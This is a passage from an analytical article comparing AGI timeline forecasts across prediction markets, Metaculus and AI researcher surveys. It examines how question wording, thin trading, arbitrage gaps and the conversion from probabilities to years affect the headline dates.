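
The average didn't climb steadily either. Early in 2025, a commenter on Manifold asked why it had apparently moved from 2027 to 2029. It had therefore fallen by about five years from the previous autumn before it began to rise.

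Comparing different statistics, or readings from different dates, can make forecasts appear to disagree when they barely do. The Metaculus question closest in wording to the clock is *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), whose median was 10 May 2029 in a copy saved in October 2025. That is about seven years earlier than the clock's 2036 from March 2026, but it may not differ at all from the clock's median in spring 2025, which was 2029 or earlier. Neither comparison is reliable, because the readings come from different days.

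### Why did Manifold's average rise?

From April 2025 to March 2026, the clock's average moved later by five to seven years. Part of this shift probably happened because forecasters changed their minds. In Manifold's yearly series, which doesn't depend on a Turing test, the chance of AGI before 2028 fell from 47% in early 2025 to 15% in the May 2026 snapshot of *Will we get AGI before 2028?*. The chance of AGI before 2029 fell from 57% to 29% in the April 2026 snapshot of *Will we get AGI before 2029?*. The Metaculus median for general AI also moved later by three and a half years during 2025.

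But the fall in the yearly series isn't a clean measure of belief. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, one trader attributed it to excitement about OpenAI's o3 model fading once people had used its successors. Another thought traders had realised that the creator was gone and that moderators would be harder to convince. In November 2025 a moderator tied the series to *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, so a NO there now means a NO in the series.

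A small part of the rise comes from time passing. When a year ends without AGI, the probability assigned to that year has to move to later years. If 2025 had a 10% probability and the average forecast date was 2031, spreading that 10% proportionally over the other years would raise the average by about eight months.

Doubt about whether anyone will hold the Turing test could have a much larger effect, because that probability goes into the 2049 bucket. Moving ten percentage points from around 2029 to 2049 adds two years to the average, so traders would have to move thirty points to get from 2031 to 2037 through this doubt alone. That is a large shift, but traders have some reason for doubt because the test has no organiser or date.

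Manifold's average can also shift because trading is thin. Between the saved copies from April and May 2025, it rose three years on roughly 10,000 mana of turnover, about 1% of the market's total. An early trader complained that one person could swing the average and that 2043 traded at three times the price of 2042 or 2044, then saw 2043 jump to 13%. Moving ten percentage points into 2043 from years that average 2031 adds 1.2 years to the market's average. Two copies with the same comments and save date show averages of 2036 and 2038, so a two-year difference may be ordinary noise.

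The 2046 reading is harder to explain. On a scale ending at 2049, it puts no more than about a fifth of the probability before 2030. But traders in the yearly series still gave AGI before 2029 a 29% chance, even after a year of falling prices. Perhaps confidence in the test collapsed for a while, someone made a strange trade, or the site displayed the wrong number.

The yearly prices behind each headline would do much to identify the cause. If traders had come to expect AGI later, probability would have moved from the near years into the 2030s. Doubt about the test would mostly enlarge the 2049 bucket and leave the earlier years in the same proportions to each other, but so would a growing belief that AGI is impossible. Isolated spikes would suggest thin trading. If the average calculated from the prices differed from the one displayed, the fault would be in the display. The saved copies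 contain only the headline, so the cause is still unknown.

### From probabilities to years

The next table puts most of the mid-2026 figures on one scale. The Metaculus figures come from drawing straight lines between its median and quartiles, so the values in between could be a few percentage points off. The table omits Manifold's clock because it gives only an average, which isn't enough to work out the probability before a given year.

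| Question | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2029 | Before 2030 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, yearly series | 3% | 15% | 29% | – | 9 May 2026; 18 April for "before 2029" |
| Metaculus, general AI | – | Just under 25% | 32% | 42% | 26 July 2026 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | 32% | 54% | 65% | Just over 75% | 26 July 2026 |
| Kalshi, OpenAI announces AGI | – | 29% | – | 45% | 17 June 2026 |
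| Polymarket, OpenAI announces AGI | 11–12% | – | – | – | May 2026 |

A reversal between Manifold and Metaculus is easy to miss in the headline dates. In early 2025, Manifold's yearly series gave 47% for AGI before 2028, while Metaculus's quartiles implied about 34% for general AI. By mid-2026, Manifold was lower, at 15% compared with nearly 25% for Metaculus. The 2026 readings are eleven weeks apart, and Metaculus's median for weakly general AI moved by ten months in less than half that time, so readings from the same day might show a smaller reversal or none.

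To express such a difference in years, use this approximation:

shift in years ≈ shift in probability ÷ probability gained per year near that date.

In July 2026, Metaculus's forecasters put 25% of their probability for general AI between 26 March 2028 and the median date, 8 November 2030, or about 9.5 points a year. They spread the next 25% over almost six years, or about 4.2 points a year. If everyone became five points more confident that general AI would arrive by the median date, the median would move about six months earlier (5 ÷ 9.5), while a five-point drop would move it about fourteen months later (5 ÷ 4.2). The same change in probability can therefore move the date more than twice as far in one direction as in the other, which is a good reason to leave converting probabilities to dates until last.

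The early-2025 comparison of the four platforms, *Forecasting AGI*, also treated Manifold's yearly markets as a cumulative curve, and noted that it rose quickly at first and more slowly after 2029. That change in slope affects the size of the gap between Manifold and Metaculus in years. In April 2025, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2030?* stood at 61%. Metaculus's quartiles from that February implied about 48% for general AI by the same date, which is 13 points lower. Metaculus's curve was rising by about 7 points a year, so the gap on that slope is 1.8 years. Manifold's curve was rising by only 5 points a year at that date, because a copy of its *Will we get AGI before 2036?* from the same month shows 66% for AGI before 2031. On that slope the gap is 2.6 years, and it is more honest to give both figures than to choose one.

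The rule stops being useful where the curve is nearly flat. The Samotsvety forecaster who gave 75% by 2050 gave 78% by 2100, a rise of only three points in fifty years. At that rate, a disagreement of one percentage point converts to nearly seventeen years.

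## Matching questions across platforms

The platform effect is easiest to measure with a matched pair, which is two questions on different platforms about exactly the same event. Any difference between their probabilities on the same day must come from pricing, aggregation, participants or incentives. Very few AGI questions have a match on another platform, so most of the evidence on how far platforms differ comes from other subjects, especially elections.

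### Equivalent, subset and unrelated questions

In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) define a match by each market's YES-region, the set of possible futures in which it resolves YES. Two markets are equivalent if their YES-regions are identical. One is a subset of the other if its YES-region lies inside the other's, so whenever it resolves YES, the other does too. For example, a market on Donald Trump winning at least 300 electoral votes in 2024 is a subset of a market on him winning the election. They call every other pair "independent", but such events can be strongly correlated, so "logically unrelated" is a safer name.

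A reader can classify a pair of AGI questions by checking for two possible futures, one in which only the first question resolves YES and one in which only the second does. The questions are equivalent if neither future is possible, a subset pair if exactly one is, and logically unrelated if both are.

| First question | Second question | Only the first resolves YES if | Only the second resolves YES if | Relation |
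|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | Manifold's copy of it | Never | Never | Equivalent |
| Kalshi, OpenAI before 2028 | Kalshi, OpenAI before 2030 | Never | OpenAI announces AGI in 2029 | Subset |
| Kalshi, OpenAI before 2030 | Kalshi, any company before 2030 | OpenAI's wording is too loose for the stricter contract | Another company announces AGI | Unrelated, but nearly a subset |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Metaculus, general AI | A system passes the easier tests but can't build the model car | A system builds the car but trained on too many SAT exams | Unrelated |
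| Manifold, yearly series | Metaculus, general AI | A system can do all intellectual work but can't control a robot | A system passes the four tests but can't learn from experience | Unrelated |

The fourth row may be surprising, since almost everyone expects weakly general AI to come first. That expectation is probably right, but it comes from beliefs about technology, and the rules don't guarantee it.

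A subset relation is useful even when the two questions are on different platforms. Call the narrower event A and the wider event B, and suppose platform 1 has a question on A while platform 2 has one on B. The narrower event can't be likelier, so *p*₂(A) ≤ *p*₂(B) if platform 2's forecasts are consistent. Subtracting *p*₁(A) from both sides gives

*p*₂(A) − *p*₁(A) ≤ *p*₂(B) − *p*₁(A).

The left side is the platform effect for event A, which nobody can observe directly because platform 2 has no question on A. The right side is the gap between the two published figures. The platform effect therefore can't be larger than the published gap, and it can be negative.

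Suppose Polymarket gives 13% to an OpenAI announcement before 2027 and Kalshi gives 29% to one before 2028. If the wording is otherwise the same, Kalshi's traders can be at most 16 points more confident than Polymarket's about the earlier deadline, which is consistent with no platform effect. But if Kalshi's figure were only 8%, its traders would have to be at least five points less confident than Polymarket's about the earlier deadline. The difference in wording couldn't explain that gap, because the narrower event would have the higher price.

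The limit is slightly looser when question A is almost a subset of question B. In general, *p*(A) ≤ *p*(B) + *p*(A happens without B). An OpenAI announcement almost always counts as an announcement by any company, but Kalshi's any-company contract requires more explicit wording, so an announcement could satisfy only the OpenAI contract. If the chance of that is 3%, the OpenAI contract could reasonably cost up to three cents more than the any-company one.

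### Matched markets on ten exchanges

Gebele and Matthes looked for equivalent and subset pairs among 102,275 events on ten real-money exchanges, including Kalshi, Polymarket and PredictIt. The data run from 2018 to August 2025. To qualify, an exchange needed at least fifty markets with more than $500 traded on each.

Comparing every event with every other one would have meant checking billions of pairs, so they narrowed the field in stages:

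1. They kept only pairs on different platforms, in the same one of twenty subject categories, and open at overlapping times. This left about 10,000 candidates for each market.
2. They used an OpenAI model to turn each market's text into a list of 3,072 numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and kept the twenty closest candidates.
3. A language model discarded the clearly incompatible candidates, then compared the rules of the remaining ones to decide whether they were equivalent or subsets.

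One person checked the results by labelling two samples of 1,000 pairs. In the first sample, mostly unrelated pairs, the person's labels matched the program's almost perfectly. The second sample came from the difficult final stage, and agreement was still high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The paper reports that the first stage lost no true matches, the second stage kept 99.9% of them, and the final false-positive rate was below 2%.

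The 99.9% figure covers only matches that the procedure went on to verify, so it leaves out any match that nobody examined. The 2% figure probably means that fewer than 2% of the accepted matches were wrong, which is at most about 260 of the 13,130 equivalent and subset relations the paper reports. It can't be the share of all unrelated candidates that were wrongly accepted. Twenty candidates for each of 102,275 events makes about two million pairs, and 2% of those would be roughly 40,000 false matches, three times the number of relations reported.

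Both the program and the human checker wrongly labelled a Kalshi market and a Polymarket market on the highest temperature in New York City as equivalent. Kalshi used the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used the one at LaGuardia Airport, which often record different temperatures. Gebele and Matthes also compared the stated criteria of matched markets and, where they could, the actual outcomes, and this was the only mistake they found. But two markets with different rules can resolve the same way by chance, so comparing outcomes can miss some differences. AGI questions have no outcomes to compare yet.

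The matching instructions would also be too loose for AGI. They tell the language model to assume standard conventions where the rules leave something unspecified, to overlook differences between standard data sources, and to ignore contrived edge cases. This works for elections, where the networks and the official count nearly always agree. But AGI has no standard convention to assume, and an edge case such as an executive's ambiguous remark is one of the likelier causes of a contract dispute.

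#### How many events matched, and how far their prices differed

About 6% of the events had an equivalence or subset relation with an event on another exchange. These linked events tended to be prominent and usually stayed open for several weeks, while the median market lasted just over a day. About 8% of Polymarket's markets had an equivalent elsewhere, compared with about 2% of Kalshi's. Before 2023, seldom were more than 100 matched pairs open in any six-week period, but by 2025 the number was routinely above 1,200.

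To compare prices, Gebele and Matthes used the seven exchanges with good enough data and concentrated on the 1,000 relations with the most trading. Even in the busiest markets, prices were typically 2–4% away from the level at which a trader could no longer profit from the difference, or two to four cents on a contract that pays $1. That is after accounting for fees and the gap between buying and selling prices, so the displayed prices would have differed by somewhat more.

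For example, suppose YES costs 40 cents on one exchange and NO costs 55 cents on another, for equivalent markets. Buying both costs 95 cents and pays $1 whatever happens. If many people did this, they would push the exchanges' prices together until the profit vanished. In many pairs of markets the profit remained, and one exchange's price stayed higher than the other's for most of the time both markets were open.

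Gebele and Matthes attribute the persistent gaps to the lack of a shared identity for events. A share in a company is the same asset wherever it trades, so someone who buys in one place and sells in another can cancel the two positions. No prediction market recognises another's contract as the same bet, so the trader has to put up the full 95 cents and wait for both contracts to settle. Few people want to commit large sums that way.

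This is a good explanation of why gaps last, but not of why they open. The obvious possible cause is that different people trade on each exchange and believe different things. The paper argues that the gaps don't come from disagreement about the event, but its evidence doesn't rule that out. It acknowledges that Kalshi mainly serves Americans while Polymarket has operated under different legal restrictions, so their traders only partly overlap. If the two groups had slightly different opinions and too little money moved between the exchanges, the same steady gaps would appear.

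Prices can differ even between heavily traded markets, as they did for the 2024 presidential election. People traded $3.3 billion on it at Polymarket and more than $1 billion at Kalshi. Before election night, the price difference averaged about three cents after costs and at times stayed as high as seven. The two contracts weren't quite equivalent, because Polymarket's depended on news organisations calling the race and Kalshi's on who was inaugurated.

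Gebele and Matthes treat Kalshi's contract as a strict subset of Polymarket's, because an inaugurated Trump would first have been declared the winner. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the networks might call the race for one candidate and the other might still take office. If the networks called it for Trump's opponent and Trump took office, only Kalshi's contract would pay. By the test above, the two contracts are therefore logically unrelated, though Kalshi's is very nearly a subset of Polymarket's. This kind of exception hardly matters for an election, but it would matter much more for a contract where nobody can agree on what counts as an announcement.

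Large gaps are also more likely to be false matches, because questions about different events have more reason to differ in price. The paper reports a simulation of a trader who always bought the equivalent pair with the highest yield and held it to the end, returning 1,219% over fifteen trades in 800 days. Because this strategy looks for the largest gaps, it is also prone to picking false matches, so anyone trying it with real money should read the rules first.

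Price differences of a few cents would affect AGI dates fairly little. On Metaculus's July 2026 curve for general AI, two to four percentage points correspond to roughly two and a half to five months just before the median and about six to eleven months just after it. But this conversion assumes that AGI contracts behave like the linked markets in the study, most of which settled far sooner.

The study also excludes Metaculus and Manifold, because nobody there risks real money. It therefore does not estimate the difference between the two platforms whose AGI dates people most often compare.

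### Metaculus and Manifold on the same 64 questions

In an earlier comparison, *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, Bosse, a Metaculus employee, analysed 64 resolved yes/no questions that had been open on both platforms. A program called MetaculusBot had copied them from Metaculus to Manifold, so the wording matched by design. Bosse chose copied questions that were easy to match rather than a random sample, and used only the period when both versions were open.

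The main measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over the time the question was open. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a steady 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, while a steady 50% forecast scores 0.25.

| Measure | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.084 | 0.107 |
| Average log score (lower is better) | 0.274 | 0.343 |
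| Questions with the better Brier score | 48 | 16 |

Bosse tested whether chance could explain the difference. If the platforms were equally accurate, a standard paired test gave a probability of 0.000132 for a difference this large. Bosse also recalculated the averages 100,000 times, each time using 64 questions drawn at random from the set, with repeats allowed. Metaculus had the better average score every time.

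These tests make the result look more certain than it is because they treat each question as independent evidence. Many questions were about the war in Ukraine, where one surprise could affect a dozen forecasts. If the 64 questions contained only as much independent information as 16, the paired test's statistic would fall from about 4 to about 2, which is borderline. The selection also favours questions that interest Metaculus users, and Metaculus usually had many more forecasters on each one. The result may therefore reflect the size of the crowd more than the way each site combines forecasts, although Bosse found no clear relation between the number of forecasters and accuracy. Bosse disclosed the conflict of interest and published the code so others could check the calculation, but neither step makes the sample more representative.

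The forecasts were usually similar, though Manifold's prices fluctuated more and some of its markets had gone stale, meaning that the price had stopped responding to news. The similarity is reassuring if the two groups reached their views separately, but less so if Manifold's traders copied the Metaculus forecast. Bosse considered copying an obvious way to make a profit and joked about writing a bot to do it. Copying would make the platform effect look smaller than it would be between two independent groups.

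#### Accuracy is not the same as an earlier or later date

It is tempting to take Metaculus's better score as a reason to correct Manifold's AGI date in one direction or the other. But a Brier score doesn't show whether a platform's probabilities are generally too high or too low. The following figures are invented, for two questions of which the first resolved YES and the second NO:

| Forecaster | First question (YES) | Second question (NO) | Average forecast | Brier score |
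|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.01 |
| B | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.09 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.26 |
| D | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.26 |

Accuracy scores don't show whether one platform gives higher probabilities than another. A platform can be much more accurate than another without tending to give higher probabilities, and two platforms can have the same score even if one's forecasts are always 20 points higher. To estimate how the platform affects the probability, one would subtract Metaculus's probability from Manifold's for the same questions on the same days, then average the differences, keeping their signs. Bosse plotted the forecasts needed to calculate this average but reported only the accuracy scores.

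Even that average might not apply to AGI. The 64 questions had all resolved, so most of them presumably concerned the near future. Overestimating the chance of dramatic news in the next three months doesn't necessarily mean expecting AGI too early.

Comparisons that don't match the questions are weaker still, even for accuracy. Hypermind (2026), a company that runs a play-money prediction market, reported that it was as accurate as Kalshi and Polymarket under a "matched methodology". But using the same scoring method doesn't ensure that the questions match, and Hypermind found that its own yes/no questions were unusually contested. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* (2026) gives a Brier score of 0.025 for Polymarket's prices a day before markets ended, while expert forecasters in a well-known geopolitical tournament had scored about 0.15 to 0.20. It warns against comparing the two because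 the tournament's questions were harder.

Brier.fyi, run by a developer who goes by wasabipesto, is probably the best place to start for newer data. It replaced Calibration City and is still updated. According to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, its code collects data from each platform's public interface to study accuracy and calibration (whether, for example, events with a 70% forecast happen about 70% of the time). The accuracy data have the same limitation as Bosse's scores, but if someone matched the questions, the underlying forecasts could be used to estimate the difference in level between platforms.

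### Will OpenAI announce AGI before 2027?

Kalshi and Polymarket both have contracts on whether OpenAI will announce before 2027 that it has AGI. These are the closest match among AGI questions on different real-money exchanges, and their rules are similar but not identical.

| Part of the rule | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to speak | OpenAI | OpenAI or an official representative |
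| What they have to do | Announce | Announce |
| What they have to say | That they "have attained AGI" | That the company has created an AGI |
| Source | "Outcome verified from OpenAI" | OpenAI's official information, or a consensus of credible reporting |
| Who decides | Kalshi staff | Holders of the UMA cryptocurrency |
| Deadline | 31 December 2026 | 31 December 2026 |

The Kalshi wording comes from Solflare's display of the same contract with a 2029 deadline. Kalshi's official title differs slightly from its rule. The derivatives regulator's register, the CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), lists the contract as "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?". The rule requires an announcement, which is a higher bar than a claim, so a trader who reads only the title might expect a looser standard.

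Polymarket's contract looks slightly broader overall. Suppose an OpenAI executive says in an interview that the company has built AGI, several newspapers report it, and OpenAI publishes nothing. Polymarket's voters could accept the executive as an official representative and the newspapers as a consensus. Kalshi's staff would have to decide whether an interview counts as verification from OpenAI. It is harder to construct a case that only Kalshi's contract would cover, but "attained AGI" could describe reaching a milestone without naming any particular system, while "created an AGI" sounds like a statement about one system. So neither contract is strictly a subset of the other. Under Gebele and Matthes's matching instructions, the two would probably still count as equivalent.

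#### The prices

For a long time the two exchanges were close. They were three points apart in early 2025, and late that year The Information reported that both put the chance of an announcement in the following year between 11% and 15%. Readings for the contracts that expire at the end of 2026 are patchier:

| Date in 2026 | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 15% | – |
| 18 May | – | 14% |
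| 3 June | – | 12% |
| 17 June | 5% | 13% |

The figures for 17 June come from a website that displays both exchanges' prices. They suggest that an eight-point gap opened within a few weeks, two to four times the typical difference that Gebele and Matthes found. But the website's history of Kalshi prices is internally inconsistent, so the 5% may be wrong.

A contract with a fixed deadline should lose value as time passes without an announcement, and the loss can be roughly estimated. If the daily chance of an announcement stays the same, a probability *p* with *D* days left becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*d*/*D*) when only *d* days remain. Kalshi's 15% on 3 April, with 272 days left, would have fallen to about 11% by 17 June, with 197 days left. Its actual price was 5%, less than half that estimate. Polymarket's 14% in mid-May would have fallen to about 12%, close to its actual price of 13%, so its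 traders seem hardly to have changed their minds.

The 5% looks even odder next to Kalshi's prices for later deadlines. Solflare's prices from April put the chance of an announcement at 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. By 17 June these had risen slightly, to 29% and 45%. If the before-2027 price really fell from 15% to 5%, the implied chance of an announcement during 2027 more than doubled, from 11 points to 24. Traders might have decided that OpenAI would wait a few months longer than they had thought. But the 5% is at least as likely to have been an error, or the price of a small trade that no longer reflected what people would pay.

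Kalshi's trading records would settle this, particularly the best offers to buy and sell at the moment of comparison and the time and size of the last trade. Kalshi publishes trading data through a public interface, which Gebele and Matthes used for their study. If people were offering to buy YES at 4 cents and sell it at 6, the 5% was a real price. If the offers were 4 and 16 cents, the midpoint of 10% would be a fairer reading, and most of the gap with Polymarket would disappear.

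Polymarket's price is better documented, but the market is small. ClearMarket showed total trading of $78,000 on 3 June, compared with $3.3 billion for the 2024 election. On 18 May, Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket contracts, showed only $10 of trading in the previous 24 hours and $9,100 in open offers, with a one-cent difference between the buying and selling prices. Struct's log covers about three days around then, during which YES shares traded between 10.6 and 15 cents. The largest trade was a purchase of NO shares for $1,860. Because the price can move four cents in three days, comparing it with another exchange's price from the previous week could create half of an eight-point gap.

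#### Could the wording explain the gap?

If the 5% was real, Polymarket's higher price fits the rules, because its contract is slightly broader. But the rules can't easily explain the size of the gap. More than half of Polymarket's 13% would have to come from scenarios in which OpenAI makes a statement that satisfies Polymarket's rules but not Kalshi's. The rules also don't explain the timing, since the wording was the same in the spring, when the prices were about level. Traders would have had to become much more worried about an ambiguous statement within a few weeks.

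That worry would have been reasonable, though, because the two exchanges could rule differently on a remark like Brockman's in September. All the prices above predate that remark, so they can't show how traders reacted to it.

The risk of different rulings also affects anyone who tries to profit from the gap. At the June prices, YES on Kalshi cost about 5 cents and NO on Polymarket about 87, so a trader could buy both for 92 cents before fees. If the exchanges rule the same way, the pair pays $1 and the trader makes 8 cents. If Polymarket rules YES and Kalshi rules NO, the trader loses the whole 92 cents. An 8% chance of that outcome would reduce the expected profit to zero, unless the opposite split, which would pay $2, was also possible. The other pair, YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi, would pay $2 if Polymarket ruled YES and Kalshi ruled NO, but it cost $1.08. So even if the 5% was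 accurate, the gap didn't guarantee a profit, and the trader would also have to tie up the 92 cents until the end of the year.

Manifold's small play-money market on almost the same event stood at 12% in March 2026, within three points of both exchanges' spring prices. This is some evidence that platform choice matters little when the event is the same, but it is limited because the three readings are weeks apart, Manifold's traders could see the other prices, and forecasts below 15% have little room to differ.

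## How far the definition moves the date on one platform

A matched pair compares the same event across platforms. The reverse comparison takes two questions with different criteria from one platform on the same day. Pricing, aggregation and incentives are then the same, so any difference between the forecasts should come from the criteria if the same people answered both questions and read the criteria, though neither condition is safe to assume.

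### Metaculus's two AGI questions

In July 2026, Metaculus's median for general AI was about 38 months later than its median for weakly general AI. That gap has been unstable. It was 74 months on 13 October 2025 and 68 months on 30 October.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap between medians | Gap in probability by 1 January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | 2026 | 4 April 2030 | 39–51 months | At least 27 points |
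| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 months | About 35 points |
| 26 July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 38 months | About 34 points |

The last column is again interpolated linearly between quartiles and medians, and its October 2025 figure uses the weakly general question's upper quartile from two weeks earlier. With these approximations, the gap in probability hardly changed between October and July, while the gap in months nearly halved.

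The shape of the general AI curve explains this. In the years just before its median, the October 2025 curve rose by only about 5 percentage points a year, compared with 9.5 for the July 2026 curve, so the same gap in probability covered more months. The 38 months therefore apply only to July 2026. By early December, Metaculus's general AI median had moved to 15 April 2030. Subtracting July's weakly general median from that date would give 31 months, but the two medians come from different days.

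In February 2025, Metaculus counted 1,591 forecasters on weakly general AI and 1,499 on general AI, but these totals don't show how many people forecast both. At least 92 people forecast only the easier milestone, and the number could be in the hundreds if hundreds of others forecast only the harder one. People who follow AI closely enough to forecast one would probably forecast the other, but they may not update both equally often, and Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight.

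The added criteria are good reasons to expect general AI later, especially the model car and the two-hour Turing test. Metaculus's separate question on a long, informed, adversarial Turing test gives a rough idea of how much each adds to the gap between the weakly general and general dates. In October 2025, its median was about 20 months after the weakly general median and about four years before the general one. So a hard Turing test might account for less than a third of the gap. Most of the rest would have to come from the car, because the exam and programming requirements are easy by comparison, or from forecasters taking "general AI" to mean something bigger than the four tests.

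The 38-month gap between resolution dates also reflects differences in how the questions resolve. If missing benchmark scores delay the weakly general question by a year more than the general one, the capabilities themselves are 50 months apart.

### Why subtracting medians doesn't give the expected wait

The Metaculus user casens asked forecasters roughly how long they expect between the two milestones, in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*. Their answers have been shorter than 38 months, so that figure may not be the gap they expect. A forum user who noticed the mismatch asked whether Metaculus was contradicting itself.

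| Reading | Difference between the two medians | Median answer to the direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Forum user's figures | 57 months | 25.8 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 68 months | 32.8 months |
| 26 July 2026 | 38 months | 28.1 months |

Commenters on the forum suggested several reasons. The most important is mathematical: the difference between two medians needn't equal the median difference, even for a single forecaster with perfectly consistent beliefs. Suppose someone considers three futures equally likely:

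| Future | Weakly general AI | General AI | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2027 | 2029 | 2 years |
| Second | 2028 | 2034 | 6 years |
| Third | 2033 | 2035 | 2 years |

The median dates are 2028 and 2034, six years apart, but the median wait is two years. The gap between the average dates, however, always equals the average wait, which is 3.3 years in the table.

Whether this is enough to explain the real figures depends on how the wait relates to the date of weakly general AI. In July 2026 the question asking directly about the wait had a median of 28.1 months and quartiles of 8.45 and 117 months, so forecasters thought a very long wait was quite possible. If an earlier arrival of weakly general AI always went with a shorter wait, the median dates for weakly general and general AI would be 28 months apart. If the wait were independent of the arrival date, the chance of a very long wait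 would push the general AI median later. Combining the July distributions on that assumption gives medians roughly 50 to 60 months apart, depending on how one draws the curves between the quartiles. The actual gap of 38 months lies between these cases, as one would expect if fast progress tends to bring both an early arrival and a short wait.

The October 2025 figures look stranger but pass the same test. If the waits were unrelated, the medians should have been about 65 to 80 months apart, and they were 68 months apart. Consistent forecasters could therefore have produced both mismatches, so the mismatch alone isn't evidence of confusion, though the forecasters may still have been inconsistent.

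The definitions might differ too. The direct question's title refers to "superintelligent AI", but a forum commenter found that the question defines the stronger system the same way the general AI question does. The commenter couldn't tell which definition it uses for the weaker system. Superintelligence sounds harder than general AI, so someone forecasting from the title alone should give a longer wait, which would make the mismatch smaller. Still, the choice of end point seems to affect the forecast. Matthew_Barnett (2020), in *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked about the wait for a "superintelligent oracle" instead, and in October 2025 the median was 22.4 months, about ten months shorter than for superintelligent AI.

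The forecasters differ as well. Only 357 people had answered the direct question by July 2026, about a fifth as many as had answered either AGI question. They may be unusually interested in a fast takeoff, or they may have forecast years ago and forgotten about the question. The median on the direct question has changed since November 2024, when it was 42.2 months and 283 people had answered, so at least some people have been updating their forecasts.

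The difference between medians is the right number for splitting a gap between two platforms' headline dates, because those dates are medians. The direct question is a better guide to how long the world would have between a weakly general system and a stronger one.

### "Any company" and "OpenAI" on Kalshi

Kalshi has two comparable questions that use the term AGI without requiring any particular capability. On 8 June 2026, Solflare showed a 71% chance that any company would announce AGI before 2030. On 17 June, the chance that OpenAI would do so was 26 points lower, at 45%.

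These are the closest available readings of the two contracts. The nine days between them probably don't matter much, because Solflare had the OpenAI contract at 44% on 3 April, a net change of one point in eleven weeks, though the price may have moved more in between. Kalshi's trading records would give prices for both contracts on the same day.

Thin trading is a bigger worry. The any-company contract stood at 64% for an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. If nobody has announced AGI by the start of 2029, these prices imply a 19% chance that someone will do so that year (7 ÷ 36). If nobody has by the start of 2030, the chance for that year is only 7% (2 ÷ 29). It is hard to see why the chance would fall so far in one year. If it had stayed at 19%, the last contract would have cost about 77 cents rather than 73. An error of a few points in any of these prices would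 therefore be unsurprising, but it would be much smaller than 26 points.

The wording can easily account for a gap of that size. The gap is the chance that only another company makes an announcement, minus the small chance that OpenAI's wording satisfies only the OpenAI contract. If that small chance is 3%, the chance that only another company announces is 29%. OpenAI has a 55% chance of making no announcement, so traders would be giving about even odds that another company makes one if OpenAI doesn't. That company could be Anthropic or Google, or a much smaller one that wants attention.

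The prices give only a lower limit on the gap in years. The any-company contract was already at 64% for an announcement before January 2029, so its median is earlier than that. The OpenAI contract was below 50% for January 2030, so its median is later. If the prices are taken at face value, the medians are therefore more than a year apart.

Traders looking for a safe profit should keep the any-company contract from falling far below the OpenAI one. That kind of trading doesn't determine how far above the OpenAI contract it should be, so the 26-point gap still depends on what traders believe about OpenAI's competitors.

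### Every task or every occupation

People on Metaculus and Kalshi choose which questions to answer, so different questions may attract different people. AI Impacts avoided this problem in its surveys of AI researchers by assigning the wording at random. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey shows most questions to a random portion of respondents, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The groups that received different wordings should therefore differ only by chance.

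*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents who had recently published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 gave forecasts for "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 gave forecasts for "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

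Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%.

| Survey | Respondents in total | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

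The difference also appeared in the first survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on that survey, put full automation of labor 122 years away. But the difference is much smaller at the 10% level. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance that AI could do every task by 2027 and that every occupation could be automated by 2037.

Some of the 69 years could come from the curve fitting, since half the respondents gave no probabilities beyond 50 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked the raw answers and found the effect was still large. When AI Impacts asked for the number of years until a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations. When it asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

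Adamczewski also found that respondents were split on occupations, with many giving a probability near zero even for 2100 and many others giving one near 100%. With answers this divided, the median can move by decades if a few people switch from one group to the other, which helps explain why the occupations date moved 48 years between 2022 and 2023. Adamczewski combined both wordings and got a median of 2073. A reader who needs one date can reasonably use it, but it hides a disagreement larger than any between forecasting platforms on this subject.

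The difference also goes in the wrong direction. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation of labor should come first or at the same time. Putting it 69 years later fits the written definitions only if people think a job includes something that isn't a task.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they list several possibilities, and some are easier to believe than others.

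One difference is that only the tasks group had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. On the raw medians, researchers would have to give only about a 7% chance (2 ÷ 30) to avoiding a disruption over the next 20 years, and hardly anyone is that pessimistic.

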